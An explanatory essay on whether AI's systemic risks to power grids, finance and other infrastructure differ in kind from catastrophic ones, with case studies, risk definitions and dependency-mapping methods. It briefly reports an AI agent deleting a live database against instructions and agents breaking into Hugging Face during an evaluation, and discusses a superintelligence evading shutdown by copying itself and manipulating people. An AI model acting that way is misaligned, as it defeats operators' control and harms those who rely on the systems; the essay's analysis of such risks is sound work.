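# Systemic risk from AI in critical infrastructure: judging whether it is foreseeable, reversible and manageable

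## What systemic and catastrophic risk mean, and where AI enters infrastructure

Power companies, banks, hospitals, transport operators and telecommunications firms are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems that keep their services running. So many people depend on some of these systems that a failure could do harm well beyond the company where it began. Some argue that people can usually foresee, reverse and manage the systemic risks AI brings to these services, and that these risks therefore differ in kind from catastrophic ones. Judging this argument requires both facts about particular systems and clear definitions, because "systemic" and "catastrophic" have several meanings in the literature, and the strength of the argument depends on which meanings are used.

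Hydro-Québec, the utility that runs Quebec's power grid, uses AI for the routine job of forecasting how much electricity its customers will draw. Grid operators need these load forecasts because they have to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment. According to the business news site Verdict, the company first tried a simple neural network on a single substation in 2018 and put much larger ones into production in October 2023. AI is now its main forecasting model. It covers the next 36 hours in fine detail, the next ten to twelve days hour by hour, and up to 42 days ahead assuming normal weather. Two older mathematical models still run beside it, and a person steps in when the forecasts diverge sharply. In a talk summary published by Argonne National Laboratory (2025), Hydro-Québec described load forecasting as a task for which AI is mature enough for everyday operations.

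During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, Quebec's electricity demand did not fall when it usually does. The oldest forecasting model predicted that it would, and an operator had to correct the forecast by 1,500 megawatts. The AI model predicted demand correctly. A fair assessment of AI in infrastructure therefore compares it with the method it replaces, including that method's errors. But one heatwave is weak evidence of how AI will perform in the next unusual event. *Load Forecasting Initiative*, from the American electricity research institute EPRI, warns that modern forecasting methods are accurate on average but can struggle in extreme events, such as the winter storm of December 2022.

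The 1,500-megawatt error was a local failure. One component was wrong, and someone corrected it. Mitacs, a Canadian research-funding body, says a significant forecasting error at Hydro-Québec could cause reliability problems, lost opportunities and added costs.

A systemic failure would require more to go wrong. Sylvain Clermont, lead author of a United Nations case study on the programme, expects Hydro-Québec to retire its older models once it trusts the new one. Suppose it has done so, and on a very cold morning the AI forecast is far too low, so operators schedule too little generation. If reserves and deliberately cutting power to some customers cannot make up the shortfall, the whole grid may go down.

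Such a blackout could become catastrophic if it lasted. Many homes and businesses in Quebec depend on electricity for heating (Ouranos, *New Climate Normals for Electricity Demand Forecasting*, 2025), so several days without power in January could kill people through cold alone. Authors disagree by several orders of magnitude about how many deaths would make it a catastrophe.

### Systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". It shows when most of the parts get into trouble together. In banking, that means many banks fail around the same time, in one country or several.

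Kaufman and Scott found that writers use "systemic risk" to mean three things. Some mean a large shock that hits most of an economy almost at once. Others mean a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on what it owes Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B then defaults on Bank C. Still others mean a common shock, in which one bank's losses lead depositors to suspect every bank with similar investments and withdraw their money, even if none of those banks was owed anything by the failed one. All three have rough counterparts in electricity. A cold snap across a continent is a large shock, and a cascade, in which one failure causes further failures, is a chain reaction. The closest counterpart to a common shock is a bad failure of one utility's forecasting software, which gives other utilities that run the same software reason to distrust it.

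Closely connected institutions can survive when one of them fails. When the American bank Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected all of them, but congressional staff estimated that without this protection, even a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, would have made only 27 of them insolvent. The rest had enough capital to absorb the loss. Kaufman and Scott concluded from this and similar cases that there was little evidence of failing American banks causing sound ones to fail. They were writing five years before the 2008 financial crisis, now the standard example of systemic risk. Their evidence therefore supports the value of buffers more than the belief that buffers will always be large enough.

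Their definition has a weakness that matters outside finance. In *Things are different today*, Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) object that it fits the bankruptcy of a single firm, the death of an animal or even the lighting of a match, since in each case a whole system breaks down along with most of its parts. A 2003 OECD report instead called a risk systemic if it affects the systems society depends on, such as health, transport and telecommunications. Renn and colleagues also find this definition too vague, because it doesn't specify how large the effect must be or how much a society must depend on the system.

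The two definitions do better together. Kaufman and Scott supply the form of the failure and the OECD supplies the kind of system worth worrying about. Systemic risk is then the risk that a whole system, and not only one of its parts, breaks down, where the system is one that a society depends on. (The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase more broadly, as Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, explain, for large-scale harms to society from highly capable general-purpose models.)

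Anyone who applies this definition has to name the system first. A blackout across Quebec is systemic if the system is the provincial grid, but it is the failure of one part if the system is North America's electricity supply. The province is a sensible boundary because its grid is not synchronized with neighbouring grids, which limits how far a disturbance can travel. The boundary is much harder to draw for banks or cloud computing.

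### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of extreme, widespread harm, whatever its cause. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* describes it by severity (the kind of impact on people and societies) and scale (the number of people affected), but notes that no definition is universally accepted.

Proposed thresholds for catastrophic risk vary widely. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, collect several, among them Atkinson's, which requires the death of at least a quarter of humanity. Bostrom and Ćirković, also cited there, put the minimum between ten thousand and ten million deaths, or between one billion and one trillion dollars of damage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gave as examples several million deaths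 or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A quarter of humanity is now about two billion people, so the highest of these death tolls is about 200,000 times the lowest.

The choice of threshold matters for infrastructure. Quebec has about nine million inhabitants. A long winter blackout there might well cause more than one billion dollars in damage, the bottom of Bostrom and Ćirković's range, but it could not come near Atkinson's threshold even if it killed everyone in the province. Whether the failure of a single grid can be catastrophic therefore depends on the threshold used. Baum and Barrett regard all the numerical cut-offs as arbitrary. They find more meaning in a definition by Baum and Handoh, under which a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. This definition is closer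 to what most people fear, but it is much harder to measure.

Existential risk, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Some writers keep the term for extinction alone, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether "potential" is the right thing to measure, rather than the expected value of the future. Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones, as is usual. A blackout that ends with power restored is not existential, however many people it harms, unless it sets off something far larger.

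### How harm arises and how large it is

"Systemic" describes how harm arises and spreads, while "catastrophic" describes how large it is. The two properties can occur separately. If a country's card payments stop working for an afternoon, a whole system has broken down, but the harm is mostly inconvenience. Chin describes a malicious person who uses a capable AI model to help develop a biological weapon and releases it. The result could be mass death, yet Chin classes the path as linear because it runs fairly directly from the model's abilities to the victims, and no infrastructure has to fail along the way. The hypothetical winter blackout in Quebec would be both systemic and catastrophic if it lasted long enough and one accepted a low enough threshold for catastrophe.

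Renn and colleagues include both cause and size in their definition of systemic risk. In their account, people face a systemic risk when a global system reaches a point where several futures are possible and they expect some of those futures to be catastrophic. Their model cases are the financial crisis, climate change and international tensions that could lead to a third world war. Under this definition, every systemic risk includes a possible catastrophe, so systemic risks cannot differ in kind from catastrophic ones.

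A definition can also tilt the question the opposite way. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines "catastrophic and existential risks" as widespread and difficult to reverse, and lists them separately from "critical system risks", which arise when AI in infrastructure or public services fails. Under this definition, a failure that people can readily reverse cannot be a catastrophe, which makes part of the argument true without evidence. The paper does acknowledge that one incident often falls under several of its categories. Keeping the question open requires separating how a harm arises, how large it is, and whether people can undo it.

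### Where AI enters essential services

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, payments, hospitals and air traffic control. Governments draw up their own lists of critical sectors. Canada's has ten, including energy, finance, health, food and water, and a 2013 American directive lists sixteen.

AI can enter these systems in three ways. It can advise, by producing a forecast or recommendation for a person who decides what to do. It can act, by changing something without a person approving each step. Operators can also rely on it indirectly, through a supplier's product or service that depends on it. A single company may have all three.

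Most well-documented AI in grid control rooms gives advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electric load and serves more than 27 million customers, had two machine-learning tools in use as of August 2025. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other forecasts demand from large customers that can vary their consumption. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. A third tool, still in development, would find the faulty input data behind unusual electricity market prices. The existing rule-based checks are slow enough that some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

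Nearly everything else in the document is a proposal, including language models that would recommend emergency measures to control-room staff. ERCOT attributes the slow pace partly to the difficulty of explaining how the models reach their results. It also cites scattered and incomplete data, staff with little training in machine learning, and security standards that limit its use of cloud computing.

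AI that takes actions is at an earlier stage in the power sector. Between 15 and 19 December 2025, the utility National Grid tested Emerald AI software that adjusts how much electricity a data centre uses. The software sorts computing jobs into urgent and flexible, then raises or lowers the number of processors working on each job in response to grid conditions. Verdict reported that National Grid would review the results before deciding on any wider use. The trial involved only non-critical computing work, so a mistake would have delayed a computing job without affecting the grid's controls.

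People have less time to catch an error when AI acts than when it advises. The World Internet Conference describes a case from July 2025, outside infrastructure, in which an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. With a bad forecast, someone has time to compare it with another forecast. But that time helps only if people use it. If an operator approves every recommendation unread, the AI is in effect acting rather than advising.

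The clearest evidence of indirect reliance comes from finance. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that a small number of companies supply the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI, and that customers have few alternatives. According to the World Internet Conference's account of the finding, a disruption at one supplier could affect several financial institutions at once if they relied on it for core activities. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An affected bank might not have chosen the AI model, or even know that it depends on one. Power companies are probably less exposed for now, because the security standards that slow ERCOT's adoption of AI also limit what it can hand over to an outside cloud provider.

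The evidence for other sectors is weaker. The World Internet Conference lists healthcare, transport and government among the areas where AI is now used, and describes systems that are beginning to help with diagnosis and treatment. By 2025, more than 40% of EU information and communication firms with ten or more employees used AI. But that category includes publishers and broadcasters as well as telecommunications companies, and a firm is counted whether it uses AI to route network traffic or to draft marketing copy. High adoption across an industry is therefore weak evidence that its essential functions depend on AI.

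### The three tests

For any of these systems the practical question is whether ordinary risk management will do, with its forecasts, backups and repairs, or whether the possible harm calls for the heavier precautions that people reserve for catastrophes. The argument about systemic risk answers it with three tests:

- A risk is foreseeable to the extent that people can identify a failure's type, path, size and timing beforehand.
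- It is reversible to the extent that people can restore the system and those it harmed, within a reasonable time and at a bearable cost.
- It is manageable if those responsible can detect a failure, contain it and recover from it before it becomes severe.

Whether a risk is foreseeable, reversible and manageable depends on the system and can change over time. Hydro-Québec can still check its AI against two older models and could return to them if necessary. Once it stops maintaining them, its forecasts may be no worse, but the risk will be harder to reverse and manage.

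## The argument that systemic AI risks differ in kind from catastrophic ones

Someone who took Hydro-Québec's gradual, closely checked use of AI as the usual case might conclude that AI in infrastructure calls for good engineering and little else. The argument that systemic AI risks differ in kind from catastrophic ones generalises from cases of this sort. No single author seems to have made the whole argument, so the version here is a reconstruction from claims that different people hold:

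1. AI built into infrastructure fails in ways that engineers already know.
2. Organisations deploy it gradually and visibly, so problems show up while they are still small.
3. When it fails, operators can restore the service.
4. Regulators and operators already manage failures of this sort.
5. Catastrophic AI risks lack these features.
6. Systemic and catastrophic risks therefore differ in kind, and people should treat them differently.

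Premises 1 and 2 concern foreseeability, premise 3 reversibility and premise 4 manageability. The conclusion depends on premise 5 as well. If catastrophic risks were also foreseeable, reversible and manageable in most cases, the two kinds of risk would be alike even if the first four premises were true.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest defence of something close to this argument. Published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, it compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and with people still in control. It separates inventing new AI methods from building products, deciding to use them, and slowly reorganising work around them. Harm, like benefit, comes mainly at the later stages, so a sudden jump in what models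 can do need not suddenly increase risk.

Their best evidence concerns high-stakes uses. They compiled about 50 applications in which organisations make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime or file an insurance claim. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a small set of hand-picked variables. Safety is a major reason, because a complex model is hard to test for every condition in which it will be used. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already spotted.

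Narayanan and Kapoor expect sector-specific regulation to reinforce this caution. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led to new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading. For AI systems, they recommend methods from safety engineering and cybersecurity: fail-safe defaults, backups for critical components, tight limits on what a system may access, and actions that people can undo.

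They doubt that anyone can reliably identify AI's risks in advance, so their main policy is resilience, the capacity to keep essential functions going through a shock and to limit the damage. This includes early-warning systems, incident reporting and stronger defences at the points attackers would target. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because many services would then rely on the same models and a flaw in one could affect them all. They cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as a precedent for this kind of failure.

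This supports only part of the reconstructed argument. Narayanan and Kapoor hold premise 2 and much of premise 4, but not premise 1. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" does not mean predictable, and call AI's social effects three to five years ahead "anyone's guess". They had in mind surprises such as AI companions, and an engineer may still know how a load forecast goes wrong. But the sepsis tool was a narrow product for hospitals, and its flaw still got through testing. On premise 3, they offer little beyond advising designers to make actions reversible, which does not guarantee that a service will be restored.

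Narayanan and Kapoor's work gives little support to the idea that systemic and catastrophic risks need different treatment. Their essay does separate "non-catastrophic but systemic risks" from catastrophic ones, and its examples are entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press. They place these below catastrophe because they are less severe, though several would be very hard to reverse. In their later guide, they recommend resilience for both groups.

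*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first. But it argues that slow adoption reflects how hospitals, banks and utilities operate and doesn't show how dangerous a technology will be once they have adopted it. It also rejects the comparison with electricity, arguing that earlier technologies complemented human thought while AI imitates it. It adds that reasoning from past false alarms, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than those people have already seen.

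The point about slow adoption seems right and applies directly to infrastructure. A gradual rollout gives a utility time to find faults, but it still has to look for them. The disagreement over electricity matters less for a load forecast than it would for an AI agent with wide access to a control room.

Premise 5 is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions and does extreme harm, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurement settled whether it would. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the risk from AI is more like that of nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. If Narayanan and Kapoor are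 right, premise 5 rests on how little people currently know about catastrophic AI. That could change with the next good experiment, so it is a weak basis for claiming a difference in kind.

### Adoption in 2026

Premise 2 can be checked against more recent figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet. Its economy chapter reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 and 70% used generative AI in at least one business function, though the use of AI agents was still at an early stage.

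These numbers are weaker evidence against slow diffusion than they appear, because they don't show how much people use AI. When a survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The 70% figure has the same weakness, since an organisation counts towards it if a single business function uses the technology. Lee Vinsel's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology in November 2026, describes the way people are taking up generative AI as so normal that it is boring. In a 2026 interview for Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the large effects to take decades.

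Control rooms fit this account better than the headline figures do. Hydro-Québec took five years to go from trial to production, and ERCOT was still moving slowly in 2025. So far, premise 2 has held for AI that advises or acts inside the grid.

The argument is much weaker when reliance on AI is indirect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow because people have to change how they work. But a bank whose cloud supplier switches to a new AI model doesn't have to change anything, and may not notice. Likewise, a utility can buy software written by AI without ever deciding to adopt AI. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the coding tool Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. Indirect adoption could be quick, and hard for a regulator to see.

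Some serious incidents have also become public only after a delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and warns that similar incidents could go unreported under EU law. It also describes two incidents from May and June 2026 that were disclosed later, including a breach of an Australian government health portal. The evaluator METR, which investigated the Hugging Face case in August 2026, found that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so they had not been deployed in the ordinary sense. Narayanan and Kapoor locate AI's risks in deployment rather than development, but a test that reaches the outside world doesn't fit that division.

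### Checkpoints for intervention

Some writers extend this kind of optimism to catastrophe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the "checkpoints for intervention" argument from several public statements. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AI would depend on people for energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, which leaves many chances to reconsider. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and switch the computers off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

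The reconstruction concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Before it could threaten humanity, it would have to pass several checkpoints:

- People decide to build it.
- They give up control of the resources it needs.
- They automate the entire economy.
- They give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They fail to shut it down once it becomes a threat.

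People can intervene at any of these, the argument runs, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues find every checkpoint after the first unconvincing. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself across networks. It might also be so embedded in power grids, finance and communications that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. They see more promise in the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, but that requires people to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. New abilities in leading models have been hard to predict, and when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined.

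This argument is hard to use in support of the claim that systemic and catastrophic risks differ in kind. If it succeeds, people can manage even existential risk, and premise 5 is false. If it fails because AI has become too embedded to switch off, premises 3 and 4 are also in doubt, since a utility can come to depend on an AI system that is nowhere near superintelligent, such as an ordinary forecasting model, once the staff who could work without it have retired.

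Checkpoints are easier to find in infrastructure than in scenarios about superintelligence. A utility decides whether to buy an AI system, whether to let it act without approval, and whether to retire the older system it replaced. The utility can make each decision without an international agreement. The danger is that retiring the older system looks routine, so nobody treats it as a decision about risk.

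### An older classification of risk

The questions behind the three tests are older than the debate about AI. In 1998 the German Advisory Council on Global Change proposed that governments judge risks by more than probability and damage. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, set out the council's criteria:

- extent of damage, such as deaths or lost production
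- probability of occurrence
- incertitude, or how much remains uncertain
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads
- persistency, or how long it lasts
- reversibility, or whether people can restore the earlier situation
- delay effect, the time between the initial event and the damage
- violation of equity, the gap between those who benefit and those who bear the risk
- potential of mobilisation, meaning the social conflict and distress a risk provokes

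A later revision made inequity part of mobilisation, leaving eight criteria. Reversibility is one of them. Foreseeability corresponds roughly to incertitude, and a long delay is one reason people fail to see harm coming. Manageability is not a criterion, because the purpose of scoring a risk is to work out how to manage it.

Klinke and Renn then sort risks into three areas. A risk in the normal area has little uncertainty, low catastrophic potential and reversible consequences that neither spread far nor last long. Multiplying probability by damage describes it well enough, and routine management is sufficient. Assessments are less reliable in the intermediate and intolerable areas, where the damage may be global and irreversible. Klinke and Renn use six classes with names from Greek mythology to choose a strategy for these more difficult risks.

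| Class | What marks it | Examples | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very unlikely, very large damage | Nuclear energy, large chemical plants, dams | Scientific risk management |
| Cyclops | Large damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes, floods, new infectious diseases | Scientific, with some precaution |
| Pythia | Both probability and damage uncertain | Sudden climate shifts, some genetic engineering | Precaution |
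| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting, irreversible damage, often discovered late | Some human interventions in the environment | Precaution |
| Cassandra | Likely and large, but long delayed | Gradual climate change, loss of biodiversity | Public discussion to build awareness |
| Medusa | Experts see little danger, the public is afraid | Electromagnetic fields | Public discussion to build trust |

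Premise 5 is weak here, because a risk can be both potentially catastrophic and well understood. Dams can kill a great many people, yet engineers understand how they fail, and Klinke and Renn recommend mainly scientific management for them.

AI in infrastructure also doesn't belong to a single class of risk. A long winter blackout after a bad forecast at one utility would resemble the Sword of Damocles class. If dozens of utilities relied on one model with an undiscovered flaw, the probability and the damage would both be hard to estimate, so the risk would be closer to the Pythia class.

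Klinke and Renn use "systemic risk" in the opposite way to the reconstructed argument. They apply the term to risks that overextend established management because of their complexity, uncertainty, ripple effects and ambiguity (experts can accept the same data and still disagree about what it means). They call foreseeable, reversible, well-managed risks normal. But they also want management to move risks into the normal area, so a defender of the argument could say that a century of engineering has already done this for power cuts. It would still be an open question whether adding AI moves power cuts back out of that area.

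### Irreversibility as a mark of systemic risk

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, oppose the argument more directly. They compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and complexity science and derived four criteria. The harm is large in scale and scope. It is collective, meaning it can exceed the sum of individual harms, as when an institution stops functioning. It is potentially irreversible. It also arises from complexity, because closely connected parts allow a local failure to cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict. These criteria for systemic risk therefore include the irreversibility and unpredictability that the argument reserves for catastrophes.

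They also distinguish four levels at which AI can produce such a risk:

- **Single model.** Many organisations use one model, and its errors reach all of them. A biased language model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation together.
- **Multiple models.** Different models fail in step because their developers used similar data or designs. Financial firms with such models might all sell at once and deepen a market fall.
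- **Model and platform.** A large online platform amplifies what the AI produces. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on X, which generated non-consensual intimate images at scale.
- **Model and institution.** AI becomes part of how police, banks or governments decide. Predictive policing can carry old biases into decisions about where to send officers.

The multiple-model case deserves the most attention from infrastructure operators because it makes a second AI supplier a weaker precaution. A second supplier protects a bank if the first one goes offline, but it may not help if both suppliers' models have the same flaw because they were trained on the same data. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes the related danger that AI systems pursuing different goals within connected infrastructure can interact in ways that are hard to predict.

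This weakens the argument less than it first appears to. Hacker and colleagues write "potentially irreversible", which leaves room for systemic failures that people can repair. They also derived their criteria from definitions, so the criteria are evidence of how experts use the term, not of how often failed systems recover. Their cases are discrimination, AI-generated falsehoods and environmental damage. They argue that apologies and model updates cannot undo the effects of systematic exclusion, but the same need not be true of an afternoon without card payments. They are right, though, that ending a failure is different from undoing its harm. Restoring power after a winter blackout cannot reverse deaths from cold.

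### Three readings of the claim

People who say that systemic risks differ in kind from catastrophic ones may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Proponents of the argument may mean that the difference is true by definition. That claim needs no facts about blackouts, so it cannot help an operator estimate how long a grid will take to recover. It does need an agreed definition, and none exists. The World Internet Conference includes difficulty of reversal in its definition of catastrophic risk, which supports the argument. But as Hacker and colleagues explain, the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI counts difficulty of reversal among the features that contribute to systemic risk. The code's specified systemic risks include loss of control over AI, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic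 Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) likewise classes both those weapons-related dangers and the disruption of critical sectors as systemic risks, and Uuk and colleagues include loss of control in their taxonomy. Under these definitions, some systemic risks are also catastrophic risks.

The claim may instead be that most past systemic failures were foreseeable and that operators restored the service. Testing this would require a sample of failures chosen without regard to how they ended. For each failure, the sample would need to record what people had warned of, how long restoration took and what harm remained. The test would also need a comparison group of catastrophes. News reports are a poor basis for such a sample because they reflect what journalists found newsworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor make this complaint about the AI Incident Database, whose entries come from the press. Because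 AI is new to control rooms, most of the cases would be outages that did not involve it, so they could show how infrastructure recovers but not whether AI makes recovery harder.

A claim about future AI matters most for policy and is the hardest to support. It needs reasons to think that the conditions that made earlier failures recoverable will last, such as working fallbacks, staff who can do without the AI, and suppliers that do not all depend on one model. Companies can lose all of these while cutting costs. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their account as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and say they do not know what will follow the period they describe. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they also discuss why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. If keeping failures manageable depends on resilience, this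 reluctance counts against premise 4.

Future systemic failures may also be steps towards catastrophes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes routes to catastrophe in which people deploy highly capable AI in critical systems and then lose control of those systems, with the damage spreading if containment fails. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says that some existential risks could build up gradually from the effects of many AI systems on markets and institutions. If so, a utility that can still run without AI reduces both kinds of risk, which weakens the case for treating them separately. Organisers of a public statement on extinction risk from AI similarly wrote in TIME that the contrast between ongoing harms and emergent risks is a false dichotomy.

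### What "typically" leaves out

A careful defender will say only that systemic risks are *typically* foreseeable, reversible and manageable. This claim is more plausible but much less reassuring, because rare failures can cause most of the harm. Suppose that 99 failures out of 100 cost $10 million each and the remaining one costs $100 billion. The defender is right about the 99, but together they cost just under $1 billion, about 1% of the total, and the average loss is roughly a hundred times the typical one.

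A record of recoverable failures does not rule out a catastrophic one. If each failure had an independent 3% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be almost a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes in 100 failures. After 100 recoverable failures, we can therefore be fairly confident only that the chance is below about 3% per failure. Even that assumes future failures will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when the technology is changing.

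*Dark Speculation* (2025) lists interference with transport systems and the coordinated failure of power grids among possible catastrophic AI risks. It treats the tails of their loss distributions as unknown, so nobody can say how likely the largest losses are. Kolt (2024) cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a reminder of the harm that can follow from overlooking such events. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust any probability offered here, since they think there is no useful class of similar past events from which to estimate AI risk. But the lack of precedents makes it just as hard to be sure that the worst failure will be like the usual one. For a particular power company or bank, the size of the worst failure depends largely on what else would stop working at the same time.

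## Finding what depends on what, and how a failure would spread

Before applying the three tests, an assessor has to find out what the system depends on and who uses it, so that they can estimate what else would stop working if it failed. Nobody can judge whether a failure is foreseeable, reversible or manageable without knowing how it would spread. Most of the method already exists, because engineers have mapped power, water and telecommunications networks for decades. AI adds two complications: organisations can share suppliers without knowing it, and models can make errors at the same time.

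### Drawing the boundary and listing dependencies

The best place to start is the service people rely on, not the AI product. For a utility, that service might be keeping homes heated through a January cold spell, and the load forecast is only one of the things it needs. The assessor asks what would happen if each of these were unavailable for an hour, a day or a week. If the service would carry on, that branch of the map can end. If it wouldn't, the supplier belongs inside the boundary, and the assessor asks the same question about whatever the supplier needs.

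The usual checklist comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. It has four types of connection. Penn State World Campus, which teaches the scheme to people who plan health care systems, reprints their examples:

- Physical: one system needs a material output of another. A coal-fired power station and a railway each supply something the other needs.
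- Cyber: a system needs information that reaches it over a network, as computerised controls for power grids and railcars do.
- Geographic: one local event can damage both systems. A power line and a fibre-optic cable may hang under the same bridge.
- Logical: one system affects another by some other route, usually through human decisions. When petrol is cheap, holidaymakers fill the roads.

Part of the map for an imaginary utility, which runs an AI load forecast on a commercial cloud, might look like this:

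| What the forecast needs | Type | Who else would lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the data centre that runs the model | Physical | Other customers on the same grid |
| Weather data from an outside service | Cyber | Neighbouring utilities that buy the same data |
| The cloud provider's login system | Cyber | Every customer of that cloud |
| A main and a backup control room on one flood plain | Geographic | Anything else on the flood plain |
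| Staff who can still forecast without the AI | Logical | Other utilities, if they cut the same jobs |

The last column matters most for systemic risk because a regulator needs it to see which operators would be disrupted at the same time. The utility could plan for its own disruptions without it.

If the data centre that forecasts demand for a grid also draws its power from that grid, the two depend on each other. CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in a glossary of infrastructure protection, says such mutual dependence is rare, although people often use "dependency" and "interdependency" as synonyms. Where it does occur, it is worth marking on the map, because a failure in one system can disrupt the other and return to the first as a larger failure. A backup generator at the data centre breaks this loop for as long as its fuel lasts.

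Logical dependencies are the easiest to miss. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complained that analysts treat them as a catch-all for human factors and rarely include them in assessments. They suggested looking for them upstream (such as a shortage of people with the right skills), inside the organisation (such as human error) and downstream (such as a company policy that affects other systems). They also noted that the tools then being developed mostly aimed to show first-order failures, meaning the systems that would fail directly after the original one. An assessor who stops at first-order failures would record that the AI needs the cloud, but could miss that the written procedure requires operators to wait for the AI's recommendation before they act.

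### Suppliers that many organisations share

A power line and a fibre-optic cable that hang from the same bridge can fail together, even though neither needs the other to work. CIPedia's *Geographical Dependency* mentions an argument that such cases are common-cause failures, not dependencies. That seems right, and it applies equally to two banks that use the same cloud service. The difference affects what the banks should do. A bank that has lent money to another can hold capital against the other's failure, but two banks that have never dealt with each other can still go down at the same time if their cloud service does.

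Finance has the best figures on shared AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure (mostly cloud services), training data, pretrained models, and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer. For clouds and models, the Board cites a 2024 British survey of financial firms, in which the top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. The top three model providers made up 44% of the model providers firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Outside companies had implemented 33% of all AI uses, up from 17%.

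These figures measure how concentrated the suppliers are, not how much would break if one of them failed. British firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly material. The Board found that financial firms had so far made limited use of generative AI for critical functions. In 2025, many firms therefore relied on the same few suppliers, but mostly for work they could do without. Firms could become more dependent on these suppliers without any change in market shares, by giving them more important work.

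The Financial Stability Board recommends indicators of three things besides the number of outside suppliers: whether a firm's essential operations would stop without the service, how many critical services depend on one provider or on providers with close ties to each other, and how long switching would take and what it would cost. Few of the authorities it surveyed seemed to be assessing how critical AI services were, and it found little evidence that any examined in depth how easily firms could replace them.

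The layers also fail at different speeds. A cloud outage can stop a service within seconds, whereas a halt in chip deliveries causes harm over months, because existing servers keep running. When a supplier releases a flawed model, the service keeps running but gives wrong answers. A firm can guard against losing a model provider's servers by keeping an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers, but its copy would have the same flaws as every other copy of that model.

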